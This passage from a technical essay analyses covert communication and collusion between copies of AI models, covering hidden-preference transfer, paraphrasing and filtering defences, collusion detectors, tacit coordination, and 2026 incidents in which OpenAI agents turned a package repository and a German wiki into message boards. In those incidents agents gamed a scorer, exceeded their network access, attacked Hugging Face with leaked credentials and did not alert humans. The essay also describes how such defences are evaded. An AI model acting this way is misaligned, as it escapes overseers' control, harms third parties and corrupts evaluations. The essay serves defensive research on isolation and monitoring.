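The first four rows are for the Pythia models, and the last is for transfer between Pythia and OLMo, another model family. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is far stronger with one.

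*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that push it towards some trait. Moving a model along its own "owl" direction makes it better at predicting the numbers it wrote under the owl instruction. A student that learns to predict those numbers may therefore move in the same direction and acquire the preference. Part of each direction is specific to one model, so the numbers are less effective at moving a different model the same way.

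### What a content filter can miss between copies

These experiments count against relying on a content filter between copies of one model. Even if the filter correctly classifies a list of numbers as unrelated to owls, a copy of the teacher can still learn the teacher's preference for owls from it. If the filter is built on a different model, the data's effect on that model is also a poor guide to its effect on a copy of the teacher.

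The signal doesn't have to be in any single item either. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that reproduced only how often the teacher used each number, with every number drawn independently. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer for four preferences in Pythia models, and 5% to 36% for one preference in OLMo models. A filter that judges one list at a time would have little evidence of the signal. Comparing the whole data set with one from an unbiased copy of the teacher seems more promising, for the same reason that Cachin's warden does better with statistics from many letters.

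Hidden preferences have also passed between model families through ordinary prose. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that content filters and paraphrasing reduced this transfer only slightly. The mechanism may be different here. Feng and colleagues describe later work in which human readers and model judges could often find faint traces of the preference in such prose.

But subliminal learning requires training. If B's weights are fixed and it only reads A's notes, these experiments are no evidence that it will pick up A's preferences. The risk arises when an operator trains the next model on what A wrote. In information-flow terms, the weights then become a storage channel, and a model trained on data labelled A should also be labelled A. An operator who can't accept that label can train a trial copy on the data and examine its behaviour before using the data for anything else.

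### Rewriting messages before delivery

Paraphrasing is the usual defence when B needs A's note but not its exact wording. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises two earlier results. In Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 experiments, paraphrasing limited their own hiding schemes to about three bits per kilobyte of text, so a 256-bit key would need about 85 kilobytes. But in *Hidden in Plain Text*, one-bit signals that had developed against a paraphraser still got through more than 90% of the time.

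*Despite Instructions* shows that the effect of paraphrasing depends heavily on when it begins. When the researchers paraphrased the final updates from the ten Sol games, the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. In three new games, they paraphrased every update from the start. The agents learned more slowly, but their final accuracies were 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% in matching games without paraphrasing. Three games are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a defence can look much better against an established channel than against agents that learn with it in place.

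In 45 of the 160 rewritten final updates, the paraphraser also changed a statement that logs were available into one that somebody was already reviewing them. An operator would have to weigh such errors against the reduction in leakage.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) proposes a better training target for the paraphraser. It measures hidden information by comparing how much a text helps the intended receiver with how much it helps a "sentinel" that can't decode it. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite another model's reasoning, rewarding it for narrowing this gap and for keeping the text useful. The paraphraser doesn't need the code, but the method requires a sentinel that can't decode the hidden information, and another copy of the model that wrote the reasoning might be able to.

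Tailor's checker rejects messages that aren't in a standard form, whereas a canonicalising filter rewrites them into one. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) presents a ten-stage filter that applies canonicalisation and paraphrasing to everything an agent sends. The filter starts with harmless changes, such as removing invisible formatting, and later makes changes that may alter the style. It also gives each destination an allowance of suspicious bits that refills at a fixed rate, and delays or cancels messages once the allowance runs out. Separate filters handle images and audio.

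Metere measured the remaining capacity with fifteen working encoders for text, images and audio. Each encoder hides known bits in a message, the filter processes the message, and a matching decoder tries to recover the bits. The remaining capacity is the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits, which is zero if the recovered bits are no better than guesses. As in Ge and colleagues' timing tests, chance produces a small apparent leak. It averages about 0.0007 bits per use for 1,000 random bits, and Metere corrects for it. The filter reduced the capacity of every channel to zero except one in images, which it could only limit because destroying that channel would ruin the picture.

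This is a good way to test a filter, because anyone can repeat the measurement and add an encoder. However, a zero means only that the encoders in the test failed. They were fixed programs chosen by the filter's designer, whereas the three pairs in *Despite Instructions* adapted to a paraphraser through feedback. Metere also acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

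### Detecting a channel from logs and replays

Detectors differ in how much access they need. The one proposed in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) needs the least. It is designed for agents that belong to different organisations, none of which can look inside the others' models. It combines five kinds of evidence from the agents' visible behaviour, including message statistics, timing and patterns of tool calls, and sets its alarm threshold using runs without collusion. The paper labels all its result figures as placeholders, so we don't yet know how well the detector works.

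It does give a version of Cachin's limit that allows for false alarms. If their rate is α and the relative entropy is ε, measured with natural logarithms, then

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2).

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and ε = 0.005, no detector that uses only this behaviour can catch more than 6% of cases.

Denamganaï gets that evidence by replaying logged prompts. If a message contains a code in its wording, rewording the message while keeping its meaning should change how the intended partner acts, but not how an outsider who doesn't know the code acts. The test therefore puts a fresh instance of the same model in the partner's place, without the partner's private instructions or notes, and compares its reaction with the partner's.

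For each listener, let p(a) be the probability of action a after the original message and q(a) the probability after the reworded one. The size of the reaction is

½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

averaged over many messages. It is 0 if rewording makes no difference and 1 if it changes the action completely. The test score is the partner's reaction minus the outsider's, after a correction for random variation in each.

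Denamganaï tested this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. The experiment had five conditions with ten markets each, and the test replayed 40 trading hours per condition. The score was 0.59 with a private code, about 0.5 when the speaker used a code and also stated an intention openly, and between −0.10 and −0.01 in the three conditions without a code. Two ordinary monitors did badly. One read only the speaker's messages and reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. The other read every seller's messages and raised an alarm in nine of the ten markets where nobody colluded.

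The result is clear, but the conditions were narrow. The researcher supplied the code, a script wrote the speaker's messages, and the agents didn't know about the test. The result therefore shows that the test can find a code that a partner follows, but not how well the test would work on a code that agents developed themselves. The test can't detect a code in the choice of what to say, because rewording preserves that choice. It also can't detect collusion between sellers who share a reward and so don't need messages to collude.

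Copies pose a further difficulty because the outsider has the same weights as the partner. If those weights already lead both to read a message the same way, both will react to the rewording and the score will shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider that runs on a different model. If the score rises with that outsider, the shared weights are probably part of the explanation.

### Reading collusion from inside the model

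An operator with access to the weights can also examine the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for this approach. The method finds a direction in the activations that separates colluding agents from honest ones in training examples. It then scores each agent along that direction, combines the scores across the group, and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. The method doesn't depend on the messages looking unusual, so a perfectly disguised message would not by itself defeat it.

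The main question is whether the direction still indicates collusion in a new setting. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) repeated the analysis on NARCBench's published activations from the model Qwen3-32B. On the core tasks, the method ranked every colluding run above every honest one. On tasks designed to differ from the training examples, the best methods ranked a random colluding run above a random honest one 79% to 85% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that corresponds to catching only 17% to 23% of the colluding runs.

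Even that false-alarm rate is uncertain, because each set of tasks had at most 36 honest runs. A detector with no false alarms in 36 runs could still falsely flag about 8% of honest runs in general. A 1% rate would also be high for a large fleet. If one run in 1,000 involves collusion, a detector that catches 20% of colluding runs and falsely flags 1% of honest ones would raise about 1,019 alarms in 100,000 runs, and only about 20 of them would be correct.

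## Coordination between copies that exchange no message

Even a perfect noninterference proof does not stop two copies of a model, A and B, from coordinating without a message. B's actions are inputs to the machine, and the noninterference equation must hold for every possible sequence of them, including sequences in which B does exactly what A does. The definition therefore does not limit what B chooses to do.

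### Correlation without influence

McLean argued in 1990 that a definition of security should not count such cases as breaches. He considered a statistical test under which information leaks if the public data at one moment depends on the confidential data a moment earlier, even after allowing for the earlier public data. He then described a harmless system that fails this test. There, a program must write each new value to a confidential audit file before writing it to a public file, so that nobody can avoid the record by crashing the system. The contents of the audit file therefore predict what the public file will contain next, but they don't affect it, because both values come from the same decision to write. McLean concluded that a breach requires causal influence as well as statistical dependence.

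Two isolated copies are much like the two files. Their shared weights and similar inputs make them act alike, but neither influences the other.

McLean found it hard to imagine how confidential inputs could carry information about public outputs without affecting them. This can happen with two copies of one model, A and B. If both tend to fetch the same package, A's request is evidence about what B's tools will return, but doesn't affect what they return. The purge test holds B's actions fixed, so it correctly finds no interference.

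This is the right verdict for secrecy, but operators often want independent judgement as well. Suppose an author instance misses 10% of a certain kind of fault. If a reviewer instance also misses 10%, independently, only 1% get past both. If the reviewer misses the same faults as the author, 10% get past both, however well the operator has isolated the two instances.

The chance of a match is easy to calculate when two copies each pick one of n options. If A picks option i with probability pᵢ and B picks it with probability qᵢ, they match with probability

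p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ.

Two copies that each pick independently and uniformly from 100 options match 100 × (1/100)² = 1% of the time. If both give one option a probability of 0.6, they both pick it 0.6² = 36% of the time, so they match at least that often with no channel between them. At 0.9, they match at least 81% of the time.

These matches can occur even when the picks are uncorrelated. Once the weights and prompts are fixed, each copy samples separately, so knowing A's pick doesn't help anyone who already knows the probabilities to predict B's. An operator can estimate those probabilities by running a single instance many times, then use them to predict how often two instances would match.

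### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people deliberately match each other's choices. In his heads-or-tails game, two people who can't communicate win a prize only if they name the same side of a coin. The payoffs give no reason to prefer heads, but people often succeed by choosing it because each expects the other to. This makes heads the game's focal point. An option can stand out because it is unique, the largest or smallest, or in the middle. Focal points are much less useful when players need to choose differently. If the two people win only by naming different sides, neither can tell who should choose heads unless something distinguishes one person from the other.

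### Correlated equilibrium

Another game theorist, Robert Aumann, described in 1974 what players can achieve if they see related signals before they choose. A random device draws a pair of actions (a, b) with probability p(a, b), and tells each player only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if neither player expects to gain by ignoring the signal. For the player told to take action a, whose payoff is u, this means that

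Σ p(a, b) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a, b) u(a′, b)

for every alternative a′, where each sum runs over the other player's actions b. A traffic light does this job for two drivers at a crossing. Similarly, if two copies see the same random number from 1 to 100 and both pick the option with that number, they always match, although each option comes up only 1% of the time. Noninterference still holds if neither copy can affect the number.

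### How often isolated models agree

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often 16 language models agree with themselves and with one another. They asked each model 12 open questions, such as to name a city, a colour or a positive number, and sampled 50 separate answers to each question under each of three instructions. One asked only for a valid answer. The others promised a reward for matching another language model's answer, or for differing from it. They also put the questions to 301 people. The average rates of agreement were:

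| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The 58% comes from similarity alone, since that prompt didn't mention another player. The rise to 72% shows that models also adjust their answers to what they expect the other player to say. For example, 1 made up 5.8% of the numbers the models chose when they had no reason to match, and 78.8% when they did.

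The averages hide large differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with itself 85% of the time when it tried to match and 12% when it tried to differ, so it did both fairly well. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself about 92% of the time whatever the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 matched itself less often when it tried to (79%) than when it didn't try (89%), perhaps because thinking about the problem gave it more ways to answer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

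In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They ran each question 90 times, in three random orders of the options. They scored agreement as the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same, multiplied by the number of options, so 1 is chance level. On the Amsterdam questions, when told to match answers, people scored 1.85, the Llama models 2.24 and the Qwen models 1.92. Without that instruction, people scored only 1.12, while the Llama and Qwen models still scored 2.02 and 1.77.

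When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly outperformed them in Nottingham, where the best answer more often depended on local culture. Models from the same family coordinated better than the mixed group. Extra reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often produced long arguments and then chose the first option on the list, even though the order was random.

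An overseer may also fail to guess what stands out to a model. When people had to guess which number a partner would choose from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, they mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime in the list. An operator who wants to know a model's focal points should therefore sample its answers instead of relying on intuition.

### Conventions from earlier contact

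Copies may also have settled on a common choice before the operator isolated them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how such conventions form. They repeatedly drew random pairs from a population of 24 agents and had each agent choose one of ten letters. A pair gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, including what its partners had chosen, but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

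With three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Agents converged by reacting to whether their letter had matched. In a version with two letters, an agent that matched in its first round kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

This process needs feedback about other agents' choices, so noninterference would stop it. But noninterference wouldn't erase a convention that the agents had already stored in their notes or that later training had built into their weights. Giving each instance an empty memory would remove a convention stored in notes, but not one built into the weights.

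When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on "A", because individual agents strongly preferred it before they had any memory. Isolating the agents would have made little difference to that choice. In other cases, agents with no measurable initial preference developed one as a group. Testing a single fresh instance can therefore miss a convention that copies would form through contact.

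### Coordination through a public market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could communicate only through their prices. After each period, both agents saw both prices, and each saw its own firm's sales and profit. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, but didn't suggest collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

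Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its price. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price at the end was 1.79, about 71% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92.

The agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Agents also tended to lower or raise their prices after a competitor did the same, so each had reason to expect that a price cut would provoke another.

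These sellers would fail the purge test, because A's price changes what B sees. They exchange no message in the ordinary sense, but the published price is a legitimate channel like the bill in Lampson's example. An exogenous public signal, such as the date, creates no interference because neither instance can change it.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested which parts of this setup matter by varying what the sellers saw and how they set prices. Hiding the competitor's price and replacing the full market history with a summary lowered prices more than any other single change. The sellers discussed the competitor in 96–99% of their written explanations when they had full histories and visible prices, but in only 3–6% when they had summaries and hidden prices. The size of the price effect is uncertain because each variant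 had only five runs and the results varied widely.

They also studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer and prices move in fixed steps. In any correlated equilibrium of a single round, each seller earns a margin of at most one price step, so a shared random signal alone would not sustain high prices between sellers who care only about the current round. But two language-model sellers kept prices high when they could see each other's prices, probably by anticipating how the other would respond later.

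### Making copies less alike

Using different models is the obvious remedy, but the results are mixed. In the matching task that Ballestero and colleagues ran, it reduced agreement from 72% to 53%, still well above the 31% for people. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested different kinds of variety in a pricing game, mostly with DeepSeek-R1 agents:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
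|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| One agent and one older learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Using models of different sizes hardly helped prevent coordination. The size difference gave them natural roles, with the larger model leading on price and the smaller one following. An operator who pairs a large model with a smaller one from the same developer shouldn't assume they are independent. A model from another developer is a better choice for a reviewer, but if it is weaker than the model whose work it reviews, it may miss faults that a copy of that model would catch.

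Varying the prompts is easier. Keppo and colleagues made one agent short-sighted just by changing its instructions, and this roughly halved the effect on prices. Ballestero and colleagues found that giving the models different personas also reduced agreement. But when Fish and colleagues gave two sellers different prompts, both still priced above the competitive level. Evaluators often can't use this remedy, because trials with different instructions no longer measure the same thing. Hiding from a model that it faces a copy of itself seems to help little. In the naming tasks, telling models that they faced an identical copy or "another person" changed what they wrote about the other player but had little average effect on agreement.

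Randomness is more reliable where the operator can use it. If the harness picks B's option uniformly from n options, B matches A with probability

p₁/n + p₂/n + … + pₙ/n = 1/n,

whatever probabilities A uses. Randomising one of the two copies is therefore enough. The random numbers must not be visible to A, since it could otherwise use them as a shared signal. Relying on the model's own randomness works less well. A higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more variable, reduced agreement in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, but even at extreme settings the models were worse than people at differing. They improved when they first listed many answers and then chose one at random.

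Shuffling the options separately for each instance also breaks up agreement based on position, such as always choosing the first. It doesn't remove a preference for the option itself. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters, and the agents still chose "A".

How much harm randomness does depends on whether the options are equally good. An operator can't randomize a reviewer's verdicts, but can randomly choose which reports a person will recheck. Neither copy can then count on a bad report going unchecked, even if they agree perfectly on what to let through.

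Hiding public signals has a similar limitation. A seller needs some market data to set a sensible price, and it can learn something about its competitor even from its own sales. In some of Bichler and colleagues' markets, one agent couldn't see its competitor's prices but still learned from its sales and profits to raise its own prices. An offline evaluation can hide much more than a working business can, because its designers can remove live web pages, shared scoreboards and results from other trials without affecting most tasks.

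### Could copies carry out a complex plan this way?

Coordination without messages is arguably too weak to support anything elaborate. At 72% agreement per choice, two copies would agree on all of ten independent choices only about 4% of the time. They would also have trouble dividing up work. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a guessing game in which ten agents received only group-level feedback. Groups of Qwen3 agents usually got stuck guessing too high, then all overcorrecting and guessing too low. In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised the pattern, but they couldn't settle on different roles to break it.

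Noninterference still sets a firm limit on this coordination. If there is no channel from A to B, the probability of anything B does is the same whatever secret A discovers during the run. Copies can follow a common policy, but they can't update it together when only one of them learns something new. In the incident task from *Despite Instructions*, an isolated receiver could only guess which connection was malicious, however similar the two agents were.

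The other two difficulties are less firm. The 4% figure assumes each choice is a separate guess, but one shared tendency can settle many choices at once. Two sellers that both want to avoid a price war don't need to guess each other's exact price in every period. Even a low success rate can matter in a large fleet. If 1,000 pairs each have a 4% chance, about 40 will succeed, which is worrying if failed attempts look harmless.

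Copies may also find it easier to divide up work when something distinguishes them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), competing firms run by language models chose how much of each of several products to sell, and ended up dividing the market between them. These agents had feedback from the market, which fully isolated copies would lack. However, operators often distinguish copies themselves by telling one to write and another to review.

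Many harmful outcomes need no elaborate plan. If an author and a reviewer both want a flawed report to pass, the author can submit it and the reviewer can approve it. Each can work out its part from its own instructions, so a secure channel for the report does not protect the operator against this. A more useful precaution is to test the reviewer on reports with known faults, some written by copies of the same model and some by other models or people. If the reviewer misses more of the faults in the copies' reports, and those faults are no harder to spot, the operator should give the review to someone else.

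## Incidents of 2026 in which isolated agents communicated

Copies of an agent that find somewhere to leave messages can coordinate without relying on shared habits. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing found at least two such places, an internal package repository and a public wiki. The repository case ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

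Two accounts of that case appeared on August 26: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and an investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### How a package repository became a message board

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, an isolated software environment, and controlled each container's network access independently. Many tasks required software packages. To keep containers from contacting public package sites directly, OpenAI let them use its own installation of Artifactory, a commercial program that stores packages and fetches new ones on request. Many of the containers shared one Artifactory credential by design.

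On May 8, according to OpenAI, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, where it accidentally left a file. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't access. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own.

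The shared credential already let the agents write files to Artifactory and read files that others had written, so they didn't have to break anything to do this.

OpenAI had at least three chances to see the problem before July 8:

- **May 26.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
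- **July 5.** Heavy traffic from agents had made Artifactory unavailable the night before. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it.

After the July 5 alert, OpenAI paused some tests, switched to a fresh installation of Artifactory and removed the shared credential from new runs. This erased the old messages. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the afternoon of July 8 agents had started a new board in the new installation, using only the permissions they needed to install packages.

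### What 1,200 agents did with the board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness, and meant to isolate them fully from one another. Before any agent posted a message, some could tell that others were installing packages at the same time by looking at the cache where Artifactory keeps copies of what it has fetched.

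At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on what became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

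Most of these agents were trying to make the automated scorer pass them on an impossible task. They had worked out the expected answers within hours, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, a check OpenAI had not implemented. Their search for clues about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On July 10 one agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, which reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems before the company shut the agents out on July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed it on July 21.

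Through the board, agents could share information that silent coordination through shared weights can't convey, such as credentials that one copy had found that morning. The board also let agents divide up work. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent.

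The agents also set up personal mailboxes and rules for putting work on hold. On July 13, after one agent had posted under another's name by mistake, some began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. The agents developed authentication within five days, which is worrying because Schroeder de Witt had warned that it would stop an operator from exposing agents by posing as one of them.

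Wijk and colleagues found that many agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, even though the agents had separate tasks and separate scores. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Operators therefore cannot rely on agents to report a breach of isolation that they discover.

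The agents probably found the board easier to use because they were copies. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that running the same or similar models on similar tasks supplied the missing context. Agents also started two boards independently, about five hours apart, and apparently invented the personal mailbox twice. Similarity between copies can therefore help them find and use a channel, even if it isn't enough for them to coordinate a complicated plan without one.

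### Impossible tasks and a habit from training

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Both findings are consistent with agents looking for unintended routes after the intended one fails. Removing impossible tasks would give agents less reason to do this, but it is hard to know which tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimated that about 30–40% of its tasks were, well above the share that no model had solved.

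Training had also prepared the agents to communicate. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed the reasoning agents had written during training, it found that in rare cases they had learned to use improvised channels without the tool, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour spread from training with the official tool, where collaboration is rewarded. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

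Erasing the messages on July 6 did not fully reset the agents. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and it thinks this training likely made the model more likely to think of using Artifactory. In information-flow terms, the weights were a storage channel from the May agents to the July agents. We don't know whether the weights carried anything more specific than a general habit, but an operator who resets every file between runs and keeps training the model on those runs has not completely separated the runs.

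### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked its research containers from Artifactory and then removed it from that environment altogether. Its report describes these further changes to isolation:

- High-risk agents must run inside virtual machines, which separate them from the host computer more strongly than containers do.
- Two independent layers of network controls surround them, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of machines.
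- They may not reach the internet either directly or through another service. Where a task requires web content, they can use only a service that supplies cached copies.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

OpenAI also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight.

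Most of these measures address escape to the internet or to other machines. They would help less against two agents that stay inside the boundary and share a service there. Two agents could communicate through the cached web service, for example, if one agent's request adds a page to the cache and the other can detect it. The repairs for the toy package cache would work here too.

### How much the investigators could see

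Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed at most thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

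*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports criticism of these terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said they made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge considering how their report might affect companies' willingness to invite investigators, but they stand by their findings.

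Within that scope, the investigators covered the main board well. They could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had. Their analysis is less reliable. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't catch for a while. Wijk and colleagues also say they can't rule out that the agents deliberately deceived them, partly because reading about agents that colluded might have encouraged the same behaviour. Isolation is supposed to make it safe to use copies of a model to report on other copies, as the investigators had to do here.

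### The public wiki

On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report from the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. They had searched the internet for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, on May 24. A moderator cleaned up the wiki on June 2, but from June 16 agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed the moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return at the start of July. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives a total of about 18,000 posts, on a site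 that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the posts carried 3,700 different names, but agents chose these names themselves, so we can't treat the figure as a count of agents.

Unlike the ExploitGym agents, these had some permitted access to the web. They seem to have been working on research questions with a time limit, and left answers for one another. TechSpot reports that some agents could reply almost at once because others had already answered their questions. The hints that Anthropic found in the git history are the same fault on a much smaller scale. Scores from such a test partly measure how well agents find each other's answers.

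The Nightingale researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents for several reasons. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, and around half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The site also received page requests from ChatGPT and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns, and the posting stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI viewed the site. The names and the cloud traffic are weak evidence by themselves, since anyone can choose a name and Azure has many customers. The visits and the sudden stop are harder to explain if the posts came from elsewhere.

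OpenAI largely settled the question on September 5, when it said that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, as Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports. It also said that its disclosure practices had to expand, but did not say when it had learned of the posts. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew weeks earlier. The company denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan adds that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki, without giving a date. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out rules for future disclosures and included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

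Researchers soon found similar traces elsewhere. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that "seemingly" came from OpenAI, so their attribution is less certain than for DSEwiki.

Nobody has explained how so many agents settled on one obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the models may have learned about the site in training. Copies of one model may also have searched separately for a site they could write to and found the same one. The wiki would then have been a focal point, which the agents converged on before they communicated through it.

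### Which condition the shared services broke

Both designs violated local respect, the unwinding condition that A's actions must not change what B can observe. On Artifactory, A could add an entry to a cache that B could list, and on the wiki, A could edit a page that B could open.

Artifactory's cache was like the toy package cache, except that agents could choose the text of each entry instead of only picking packages from a list, so the channel could carry much more data. The agents posted about 973,000 fragments of files in roughly five days, more than two per second. If each fragment held only 100 characters, at six bits per character, the channel carried about 1,300 bits per second, 13 times the threshold for a high rate in the US Defense Department's criteria.

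A shared resource matrix would almost certainly have exposed the Artifactory channel, because the analyst only had to know that installing a package could change the cache and that every agent could read it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory's designers never set out to keep users' activity separate, so OpenAI had no promise of separation to rely on.

The matrix would have been less helpful for finding every path. The agents found at least three ways to leave messages in Artifactory besides the main board, and an analyst who listed and blocked one path could easily have missed the others. Similarly, a new board appeared two days after OpenAI removed the shared credential. Giving each agent its own repository, or a common read-only one, would close all these paths without anyone having to list them.

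However, finding the channel was only part of the problem, because OpenAI's responders already knew about a message board on June 27. OpenAI says its old controls addressed uncontrolled network traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what a model did on the network. That list doesn't include communication between runs. Notes in an internal cache may look harmless under a policy about reaching the outside world, but each one breaches a policy that requires runs to be separate. Writing down the separation policy first would probably have helped, because the June alert would then have shown a clear violation.

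To cover the wiki, the matrix would need a row for every website that a visitor can change, and no operator can write that list. Willison infers that OpenAI's sandbox mostly limited agents to requests for reading pages, on the assumption that reading can't change a site, which is false for some old wiki software. Ryan had noted more generally that such rules depend on what "read" and "write" actually do. An operator who wants real separation should replace the live web with a frozen copy.

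### Which steps needed a flaw in a trusted component

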